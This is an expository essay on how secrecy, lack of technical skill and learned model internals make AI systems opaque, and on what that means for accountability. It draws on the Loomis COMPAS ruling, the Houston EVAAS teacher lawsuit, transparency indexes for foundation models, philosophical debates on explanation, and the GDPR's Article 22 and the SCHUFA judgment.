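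In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale examines secrecy in reputation scoring, internet search and finance. Companies in these fields collect more and more information about people, who learn very little about how the companies use it. Pasquale distinguishes between real secrecy, which relies on barriers such as locked doors and passwords, and legal secrecy, which obliges insiders to keep quiet. A third tactic, obfuscation, can defeat even a duty to disclose, because a company that has to hand over its records can bury the important ones among millions of pages.

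Legal secrecy was at issue in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

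Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how the software weighed the facts about a defendant. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check the method. The justices disagreed because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could have corrected any wrong answer, or argued that other evidence showed the scores to be inaccurate.

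This reply addresses the inputs to COMPAS but not the rule it used to weigh them. Loomis could have objected if the report had overstated his arrests, but neither he nor the judge could have known if COMPAS gave arrests far too much weight. A defence expert testified that the court did not know which state's population the program had compared Loomis with.

The justices did restrict the use of COMPAS. A judge may consider the scores but may not treat them as decisive, and every report that contains them must carry four warnings, including that Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold its method and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful with a score but has little idea how far to discount it. The trial judge also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the case did not test what happens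 when a score from a secret method affects the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in 2017.

People create this form of opacity, so they can also end it. Legislators can require companies to disclose their methods. Where disclosure would do real damage, an auditor can inspect the system in confidence, which Danaher compares to the regulation of medicines. But everyone else must then rely on the auditor's word. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot by itself produce the trust and accountability that public disclosure makes possible.

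Outsiders can learn something about a secret system by studying its results. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores using data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It concluded that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. A study like this can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but Loomis could not have used it to find out which of his 21 answers had raised his score.

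### Lack of technical skill

Disclosure helps only those who can read what a company discloses. Suppose the bank publishes its formula for the probability *p* that an applicant will default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10})}}$$

The *x*'s are ten facts about the applicant, the *w*'s are their weights and *b* is a constant. If *x*₁ is the number of missed payments and *w*₁ is 0.7, a statistician can see that each missed payment roughly doubles the predicted odds of default, because *e*^0.7 is about 2. Most applicants could not work this out, even though the rule is simple and the bank has hidden nothing.

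Judges can also find an AI system opaque. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome in Loomis's case, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the program worked and got few answers. Secrecy was partly to blame, but the court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, which Abrahamson called a mistake.

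Her opinion also cites a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A judge could learn to follow a rule based on four facts, which suggests that the court's difficulty had more to do with secrecy and unfamiliarity than with crime prediction being inherently incomprehensible.

The remedies for this form of opacity are education and expert intermediaries. Danaher suggests teaching programming in schools, as many already teach foreign languages, and reports Burrell's suggestion of training specialist journalists. Education is slow, and few people will study statistics to contest one loan refusal. An intermediary is faster, but the person who needs help must be able to trust the intermediary. Northpointe, for example, knew more about COMPAS than anyone else but had a financial interest in its continued use. Abrahamson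 thought the court could have read the company's brief with that interest in mind.

### Learned rules and human reasons

Even an expert with full access to a system may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output. Burrell attributes this third form of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and the way people reason. One of her examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

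A classroom version of such a network might take an image of 20 by 20 pixels, which gives it 400 brightness values as input. It passes them to 25 hidden units, so called because they lie between the input and the output. Hidden unit *j* multiplies each brightness value *x* by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and applies a function *g* that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

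$$h_j = g\left(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{400} w_{ji}\,x_i\right)$$

Ten output units, one for each digit, combine the 25 hidden values in the same way, and the digit with the highest output is the network's answer. The network has 25 × 401 + 10 × 26 = 10,285 parameters.

Anyone with a copy of a digit-recognition network that has 400 input pixels and 25 hidden units can print all its weights on about 200 pages, at fifty to a page. Suppose the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, and an engineer looks up the weight between pixel 183 and hidden unit 12. The weight is −0.31, so a brighter pixel slightly lowers the unit's value. To learn how this affected the mistake, she would also need to consider the unit's other 399 input weights, its ten connections to the output units, and how the other 24 hidden units responded to the same image.

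A person would explain how a 7 differs from another digit by pointing to its strokes, such as the bar across the top. When Burrell looked at pictures of the weights of a neural network's hidden units, she found patterns that looked much like noise, with no bars, loops or diagonals. Training does not favour a network that divides the task into parts people would recognise.

Her other example is a spam filter, which gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words that appear in an email:

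$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the email contains word *i* and 0 otherwise, and the filter marks the email as spam if *s* is above zero. "Our" and "click" had some of the largest weights towards spam. People tend to recognise spam by its genre, such as a stranger's offer of a share in a fortune in return for help moving it abroad. The filter ignores word order and has no weight for genre. It may mark the email as spam because of many small weights, some of them for words that nobody would find suspicious. The weights also depend on one another. If "click" and "visit" usually appear in the same emails, training can put most of the weight on either word, so the weight on "click" does not measure how suspicious that word is.

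The spam filter is a weaker example of opacity than the digit network. An engineer who sorts the words in a rejected email by weight will get a rough idea of why the filter rejected it, and may notice that "our" counts for too much. The digit network's weights aren't labeled with words, so she would learn very little from sorting them.

Danaher also includes in this form the sprawling programs that large teams assemble from older code. These are hard to understand, but unlike the individual weights in the digit network, each part was written for a purpose, which a patient reader might be able to recover.

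### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science had already identified a similar problem in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if she could never know them all, given the kind of being she is. A climate simulation, for example, performs far more calculations than any scientist could check, even if she wrote the equations.

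Because the definition refers to a particular person at a particular time, it also covers opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. The bank's formula is opaque to the applicant before the bank publishes it, and may stay opaque until she learns some statistics. Neither kind of opacity is essential, because she could overcome both.

Whether a large neural network is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant. If every parameter is relevant, no one could know them all. Reading the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model at one per second, without stopping, would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would not remember them. But a higher-level description may be enough, just as a doctor can explain a fever without following every molecule in the patient's body. Researchers who study the internals of language models hope to find such descriptions.

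Other philosophers have found Humphreys's definition too restrictive. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, agrees that simulations involve too many computations to check by hand but argues that this is only part of what makes them opaque. He proposes defining a method's opacity as its disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This seems right for AI. If a system were opaque to anyone who didn't know *all* the relevant elements, it would be just as opaque to an applicant who knew nine of the bank's ten weights as to one who knew none.

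Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, applies the idea to AI and identifies two obstacles. People have access to a deep neural network's operations, but there are too many to survey. The operations are also sub-symbolic, so each one is hard to interpret. The two obstacles can occur separately. A climate simulation has too many steps to survey, but its quantities are temperatures and pressures, which scientists understand. The digit network is small enough to print, but its weights do not correspond to anything people have a name for. The largest networks have both obstacles.

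Opacity makes an AI system's mistakes hard to predict. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Engineers generally find such errors through extensive testing, because they do not understand the system well enough to anticipate them.

### How the three forms combine in large language models

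A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, is usually opaque in all three ways. The best measure of the secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their main model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed much more about the rules for using their models than about how they had built them:

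| Subject | Share of indicators met, average of 13 companies |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Computing power used to build the model | 26% |
| How the company acquired the data | 31% |
| Basic information about the model, such as its size and design | 38% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Eight of the companies met none of the five indicators on their training data's properties. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing what they trained on, and that some companies regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. But IBM met every indicator on data and computing power, so companies that withhold this information are at least partly choosing to.

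The average had been 58 in 2024. The fall probably overstates the decline in openness, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter, and received reports from only seven companies, down from 14 the year before. But openness did decline in some cases. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

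Some developers release their model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Five of the 13 companies in the Index had done this for their main model, yet three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, still scored in the bottom half. Developers of the most capable models mostly don't release the weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a leading capability ranking in September 2026 were all closed. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

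*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 models with downloadable weights. The 27 models that offered little beyond the weights met 5.2 indicators on average, while the 14 that also came with substantial training code and information about data met 16.1. Newer versions were often less well documented than older ones. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. For instance, Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion drawn from each, but its later reports gave no equivalent breakdown.

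Many recent models also write a chain of thought, the step-by-step text before an answer, which the developer may hide. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The Index now includes an indicator for whether users can see this text. Even users who can see it cannot be sure why the model gave its answer, because the text may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

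Lack of skill is another barrier, even when companies have published the information. For six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched the public documents both manually and with an AI agent. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant. Telling the two apart often required deep expertise, so an ordinary user has little chance of doing it alone.

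The third form of opacity remains even when a developer hides almost nothing. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. The highest score, 38 out of 42, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers released its training data, code and all 70 billion parameters. Anyone can inspect those parameters, but they don't explain why the model gave a particular answer, just as the 10,285 numbers in the digit network don't explain why it misread a 7.

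Publishing code therefore addresses only secrecy, and often only partly. The code for a language model mostly describes how to train and run it, while the rule that turns a question into an answer is in the weights. Explainable AI targets the third form of opacity. Its methods are meant to give a reason for the output that a person can follow, which a complete list of parameters does not provide. They cannot force a company to disclose anything, and a loan applicant may still need an expert to interpret the results.

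## How opacity gets in the way of accountability

Accountability involves several steps, and opacity affects some more than others. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a public agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to tell the forum what it did, then explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish an agency but can expose its mistakes to a parliament that can.

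Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because an organisation can publish information without facing anyone who will examine it.

Opacity mostly obstructs the explanation. A bank that uses a black box can still report a refused applicant's score and the records that went into it, but it cannot say why those records led to that score. This also weakens the later steps of accountability, because the bank cannot usefully answer questions about the score and an ombudsman has little basis for judging the refusal.

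### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that belongs to the software company SAS. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and nine teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), explains that the model compared the growth in students' test scores with the state average for the same grade or course. In outline, a teacher's rating depended on this index, in which the standard error measures statistical uncertainty:

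$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{students' average growth} - \text{state average growth}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average, and an index under −2 meant "well below" average. If a teacher's students gained 3.1 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5, her index would be −2.07 and she would get the lowest rating. If they gained 2.9 points less, her index would be −1.93 and she would get the next rating up.

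In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported that 20 to 25 percent of teachers with that rating left in each school year from 2011 to 2014.

SAS treated its software as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information it gave them. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher would. Bovens's steps show how little a teacher could gain from a hearing:

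| Step | What the district could do if it proposed to dismiss a teacher |
|---|---|
| Inform | Give her the score, a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to her |
| Explain and justify | Point to its policy on low scores, but not explain how the software had produced hers |
| Answer questions | Let her cross-examine its witnesses, from whom SAS had kept the calculation secret |
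| Submit to judgement | Put its case to a hearing examiner, who could not tell a correct score from a miscalculated one |
| Face consequences | Escape any for a wrong score, since nobody could show that it was wrong |

Some teachers never reached a hearing. The union's president identified twelve members who had lost their contracts over low scores, and all of them had resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any dismissal proceedings.

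The teachers relied on a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers. Laboratory tests had found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The Houston court agreed that the teachers also needed a chance to test the evidence against them, and in May 2017 it allowed this claim to go to trial. The district had objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its secrets. The court replied that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might have to give up a policy that depended on them.

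The teachers lost on their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The court was willing to let governments use "blunt tools", even ones that produce only marginal results. It therefore treated whether the scores were of some use across the district as a separate question from whether a particular teacher could check that hers was correct. Only the second question went to trial, and the parties settled before a court could answer it. According to the union's announcement, which Ravitch (2017) reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she could not independently test or challenge her score. The AFT, the national teachers' union, said the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel with faculty representatives to discuss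 how it appraised teachers.

EVAAS was opaque mainly because SAS kept it secret. The accuracy at issue was whether a teacher's score had been calculated correctly, and full disclosure might have let an expert check that by recalculating it. Disclosure would help less if a large neural network had produced the score, because an expert could reproduce the score without learning why it was low.

### Blame, correction and contest

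People may hold an organisation to account in order to assign blame for a past harm, to correct the AI system, or to let someone contest a decision made about them. Opacity hinders some of these purposes more than others.

People can often assign blame without understanding the system. The judge in Houston did not need to read any of the code to see that the district had failed to audit the scores. An investigator mostly needs to know what people knew about a system, what they did to test it and why they decided to use it.

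Correcting a system usually requires knowing what went wrong. Bovens sees learning as one of the main purposes of accountability, because the threat of consequences gives officials a motive to look for better methods. But that motive does little to help a bank that does not know why its program turned down good customers. Buijsman grants that engineers can diagnose some mistakes from patterns in a system's outputs. Even when developers know the cause, they may not be able to fix the problem, since they have few ways to change a trained model except to retrain it on different data.

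In Houston, even known errors in teachers' scores could go uncorrected. The district told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis for every teacher, which would cost money and might change everyone else's results. Because the scores depended on one another, a teacher also could not fully verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

To contest a decision, a person needs information about her own case, early enough to use it. Buijsman distinguishes objections to the data from objections to the reasoning. A loan applicant who sees the records the bank used can point out that one of the debts belongs to somebody else. If the records are right but the program gave too much weight to a debt she is about to repay, she needs to know about that weight to object to it. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed letting people affected by a decision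 suggest a different rule, which the organisation would have to compare with its own. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque model, because nobody can say exactly where the model draws the line or how the applicant's rule differs from it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. But the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave, so it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

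The usual reply is that developers and the organisations that use their products remain answerable for choosing an opaque tool. Peters (2024) defends a version of this reply in *Living with Uncertainty*, part of a debate with philosopher Inkeri Koskinen about AI in science. Peters argues that developers can answer for how a model processes information without knowing everything about how it does so, because they select the training data, attack the model to find its weaknesses, remove inputs that should not matter and retrain it. If opacity removed this responsibility, developers could escape it by pointing to the opacity of their own products. Koskinen denies that developers can vouch for an opaque model's reasoning, but agrees that they are morally responsible for building a tool they cannot vouch for.

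This reply weakens Matthias's argument, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict the particular harm that results. A bank knows that its program will sometimes refuse people it should have accepted, and uses it anyway. But if the developer tested the program carefully and the bank monitored it, the program could still make a mistake that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Nobody would be to blame for that mistake, so Matthias may be right about some of the harms that learning machines cause. Someone may still have to put such harms right, and in this case the bank can owe the applicant a correction and perhaps compensation.

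A more ordinary difficulty is what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that outsiders cannot tell who did what. AI involves even more people, because those who collected the data, trained the model, bought it and acted on its output may work for different companies. One solution is to hold the whole organisation accountable and let it sort out its staff's responsibilities. The court in Houston did something like this when it made the district answer for scores that SAS had calculated. Bovens considers it fairer to judge each official by what he or she contributed, but outsiders cannot do this without knowing who did what.

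### Is accuracy enough?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to insist on explanations if a system is accurate enough. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they did not understand. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also done great harm with treatments based on plausible theories. London concluded that where doctors know little about causes, preferring explainable models to more accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed and subject others to unnecessary tests.

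In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued that a doctor may trust an opaque system's output if a reliable process produced it. Their standard of reliability covers more than test results. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test, but it would still be unreliable by their standard because experts know that facial structure is no guide to criminality. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can remove opacity. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to trust that explanation, and relying on a third program for the reason raises the same problem.

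Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually have other ways to achieve the goals for which they want explanations. A regulator looking for discrimination, for instance, can compare decisions across groups.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers that aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic model makes or supports a decision. A doctor who does not know how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped other patients with the same symptoms. A model that makes the diagnosis takes over the part of her work that she could normally give reasons for. Buijsman also rejects the regress, because some explanation methods are simple enough to check and correctly describe part of a model's behaviour, even if they leave much of it unexplained.

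The accuracy-first argument is strongest when someone is deciding whether to adopt a system. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs has good reason to want the one that makes fewer mistakes. But reliability describes how a method performs over many cases, and a person who contests a decision is concerned with only one. If a program is right 95 times out of 100, a patient has good grounds to expect a correct diagnosis, but she has the same difficulty as the teachers in Houston, because the figure does not help her find out whether her diagnosis is one of the five wrong ones.

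Other philosophers hold that people have a right to reasons even when the outcomes are good. Kate Vredenburgh bases this on a right to "informed self-advocacy". People need to know the rules that affect them so they can plan their lives, and how those rules were applied so they can challenge mistakes and unfairness. Seth Lazar bases it on political legitimacy. AI systems give some people power over others, and in a democracy those who hold power must use it through proper procedures and with proper authority. A benevolent official who decided everyone's benefits correctly but in secret would still not meet these requirements.

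In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) explains why opacity might matter even if a system were perfectly reliable and fair. Understanding why something happened partly means knowing what would have changed it. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected because of weak references can get better ones. If the employer's program is opaque, she does not know whether to replace her references, take a course or apply for a different kind of job. A second, equally opaque program might confirm that the decision was correct, but she would still be unable to plan.

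Much of what Vredenburgh and Lazar want could come from information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, error rates and appeals procedure, rather than from an explanation of each output. That information would be enough for a citizen who objects to the use of the system. Buijsman points out in the 2026 paper that someone who accepts the system but believes it made a mistake in her case would need more.

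### Explaining the decision instead of the model

The accuracy-first philosophers assume that a more accurate system leads to better decisions. Buijsman disputes this with an argument that is also based on outcomes. In most high-stakes settings, a person makes the final decision with the system's help, and experiments have found that people often follow outputs they should reject, and vice versa. Organisations also make better decisions over time if they can find and correct their mistakes, which is harder without explanations. A less accurate system that people can question might therefore produce better results than a more accurate but opaque one. Buijsman accepts that this prediction will sometimes be false. If an opaque system does lead to better results, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

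Buijsman concludes that people need to be able to explain the decision, but that the model can stay opaque if its role is suitable. One system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help to decide between them, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to explain her diagnosis. A health insurer uses a model to screen claims and pays automatically when the score is high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without the model's help and can give the reasons for any rejection.

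The insurer's arrangement works because nobody needs to contest a payment. It would not work where approving one person means refusing another. If a hospital used an opaque model to allocate the first ten kidneys and left doctors to allocate the rest, nobody could explain to the other patients why they were not given one of the first ten.

It also depends on the human judgement being independent. In Houston, the district could have used low scores only to decide which classrooms to visit, then based dismissals on what the observers saw. But the teachers alleged, and the district denied, that supervisors had to adjust their ratings of classroom practice to match the scores. If the allegation was true, the observers' reasons would have hidden the model's influence, and a teacher could have refuted every one of them without addressing the real cause of her rating.

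### Are people black boxes too?

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many demands on AI set a double standard. Judges and committees also make decisions by processes that nobody fully understands, and people accept fairly crude explanations from them. As Vaassen notes, a committee might report that a candidate's references were unconvincing, but it would never report what went on in its members' brains. By the same standard, a program should not have to reveal all its inner workings.

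Defenders of explicability reply that people's decisions are often easier to explain than they seem. A doctor may be unable to say why she made a diagnosis, but her colleagues can examine her training, the norms of her profession and the practices of her hospital. An AI model has not absorbed social norms in this way. The reply is most convincing for patterns of decisions, such as a hospital's tendency to take some patients' pain less seriously, because a doctor's training seldom explains why she reached one diagnosis rather than another in a particular case.

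Peters gave a different reply in 2022, arguing that people tend to adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they give. A loan officer who says that she refused an applicant because of his debts will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with similar debts, and her colleagues can point it out if she does not. Her reason may have been partly a rationalisation when she gave it, but it becomes a more reliable guide to her later decisions. When a program explains a model's output, the explanation does not make the model's later outputs fit it in this way.

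Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2021 that the double standard is sometimes justified. One consideration in its favour is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every branch of a bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants who come to her desk. Vaassen avoids the double standard by making the same demand of human and AI decision-makers. A job applicant needs to know what counted against her, whether a committee or a program rejected her.

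In Bovens's account, accountability requires someone to give reasons, answer questions about them and face consequences if the reasons are bad. People can do this without anyone reading their minds. Texas law entitled a teacher facing dismissal to cross-examine each witness against her. A head teacher who had rated her poorly would have had to describe what he saw in her lessons, and she could have challenged him on it. She could not cross-examine the software, and SAS would not let anyone answer detailed questions about it.

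Zerilli and colleagues are right that complete transparency is too much to ask. Peters makes the same point against Koskinen, arguing that scientists could not trust one another if they could trust only those whose reasoning was fully open to inspection. A neuroradiologist supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to the plaques on a scan and citing her training and record of accuracy. Peters thinks an opaque model could in principle offer similar support if its developers used several methods to check that the features in its explanations influenced its outputs.

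### Explaining and justifying

An explanation of a decision can be true and complete without showing that the decision was right. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, a man donates blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and expects the blood service to test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

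Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by AI need justifications more than explanations. Suppose a program puts a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney. He is owed morally relevant reasons, such as the urgency of other patients' needs or his chances of surviving the operation. A perfectly transparent program could still be unjustifiable, for instance if it moved patients down the list for driving a red sports car. They conclude that people can trust an opaque model if it is reliable and its use is justifiable.

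The argument builds on an earlier criticism of post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after engineers have trained an opaque model. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen call these methods "insincere-by-design". They argue that such explanations often cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision, guide people's plans or support judgements of blame. They prefer models that people can read, but admit these are sometimes less accurate. The 2026 paper therefore argues that people who use a black box should supply the moral reasoning themselves rather than automate it.

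The paper compares this with the work of an appeals judge, who examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not the trial judge's hidden motives. But the trial judge had to write and sign that opinion. If a black box makes the decision and an official writes the justification afterwards, nothing guarantees that the official's reasons had anything to do with the outcome. A hospital could give excellent reasons for treating the most urgent cases first while its program actually ranked patients by postcode.

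Another example from Babic and colleagues suggests that justification requires explanation. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it is turning away Black patients four times as often as White ones. This might be because the White patients are sicker, or because the hospital's measure of sickness misses more cases among Black patients. Babic and colleagues say the policy may be justifiable in one case but not the other. To tell whether it is justifiable, the hospital has to learn why the disparity arose. It may not need an explanation of each patient's result, but it needs more than a good moral argument for treating the sickest first.

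Bovens's definition of accountability requires actors to explain their conduct as well as justify it. The Houston school district could justify dismissing ineffective teachers, an aim few people would object to, but it could not show that the teachers it wanted to dismiss were ineffective.

### Testing in place of explanation

In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a form of accountability that does not depend on explanations or on publishing code. They wanted organisations to prove that they had applied the same rule to everyone and had fixed it in advance. Cryptography makes this possible even if the rule is secret:

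1. Before it makes any decisions, the organisation publishes a commitment, a string of characters that hides the rule but would no longer match it if anyone changed it.
2. After each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule gives this result for this person's data without revealing the rule.
3. If a court or regulator wants to know whether the rule itself is lawful, it can order the organisation to disclose the rule and check it against the commitment.

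With such a system, SAS could have kept its software secret and still proved to each teacher that it had calculated her score in the same way as everyone else's. This would have answered part of the court's concern. But the proof would not have caught errors in the test results or the software, or shown that the scores measured good teaching, because it would have confirmed only that SAS had applied the same rules to every teacher.

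An audit can look for these other problems. An auditor might trace a sample of scores back to the original test papers, run the software on made-up classes for which the right answer is known, or check whether teachers with large classes get lower scores. These checks don't require an explanation that a teacher could follow, but they do require an auditor who has access to the system and is independent of its owner. The district could have made an audit a condition of buying the software.

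An audit is better suited to correcting a system and assigning blame than to helping someone contest a decision. If it found errors in 2 percent of the scores, the district would have to fix the software, and anyone who knew about the errors and ignored them would be to blame. A teacher facing dismissal would still not know whether her score was wrong. She would need someone to test her own score, just as the air traffic controllers had needed their samples tested.

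## What the law requires to be explained

Legislators have turned parts of the demand for explicability into duties that people can enforce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers decisions that computers make about people without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with help from an AI system. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whatever technology they use.

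### What the GDPR says

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller to tell people if it makes automated decisions about them and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for this information at any time. A loan applicant, for example, would normally use it after a refusal.

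These automated decisions are the ones covered by Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

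Recital 71 says that people should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recitals are introductory passages that set out a law's aims, and they are not binding by themselves.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In a paper first circulated in 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR created a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could learn, for example, which inputs mattered most.

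Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. Recital 71 was not binding, and legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding text during negotiations. The controller has to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it makes any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they read it the same way. On this reading, a bank would have to tell applicants that it scored them on their income and debts, but not why one of them had scored badly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi still recommended adding the right to Article 22.

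Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data went into it can infer why it produced a particular result. This is true of a credit formula with ten weights, but much less so of a large neural network.

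Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right to an explanation would be much use even if it existed. It would cover only a narrow class of decisions, and a person harmed by a decision usually wants it changed, which an explanation does not do.

### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it did not make decisions, because lenders were free to use its scores as they liked.

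The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could have been unable to get an explanation from either the lender or the agency, because the lender usually did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say that it had not made a decision.

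After SCHUFA, the agency as well as the lender must comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the prohibition therefore applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions.

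Under the "draws strongly" test, Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, and the applicant may then lose the right to information that goes with it. This gives lenders a reason to involve a person in the decision, but the applicant will find it hard to tell whether that person did more than approve the score.

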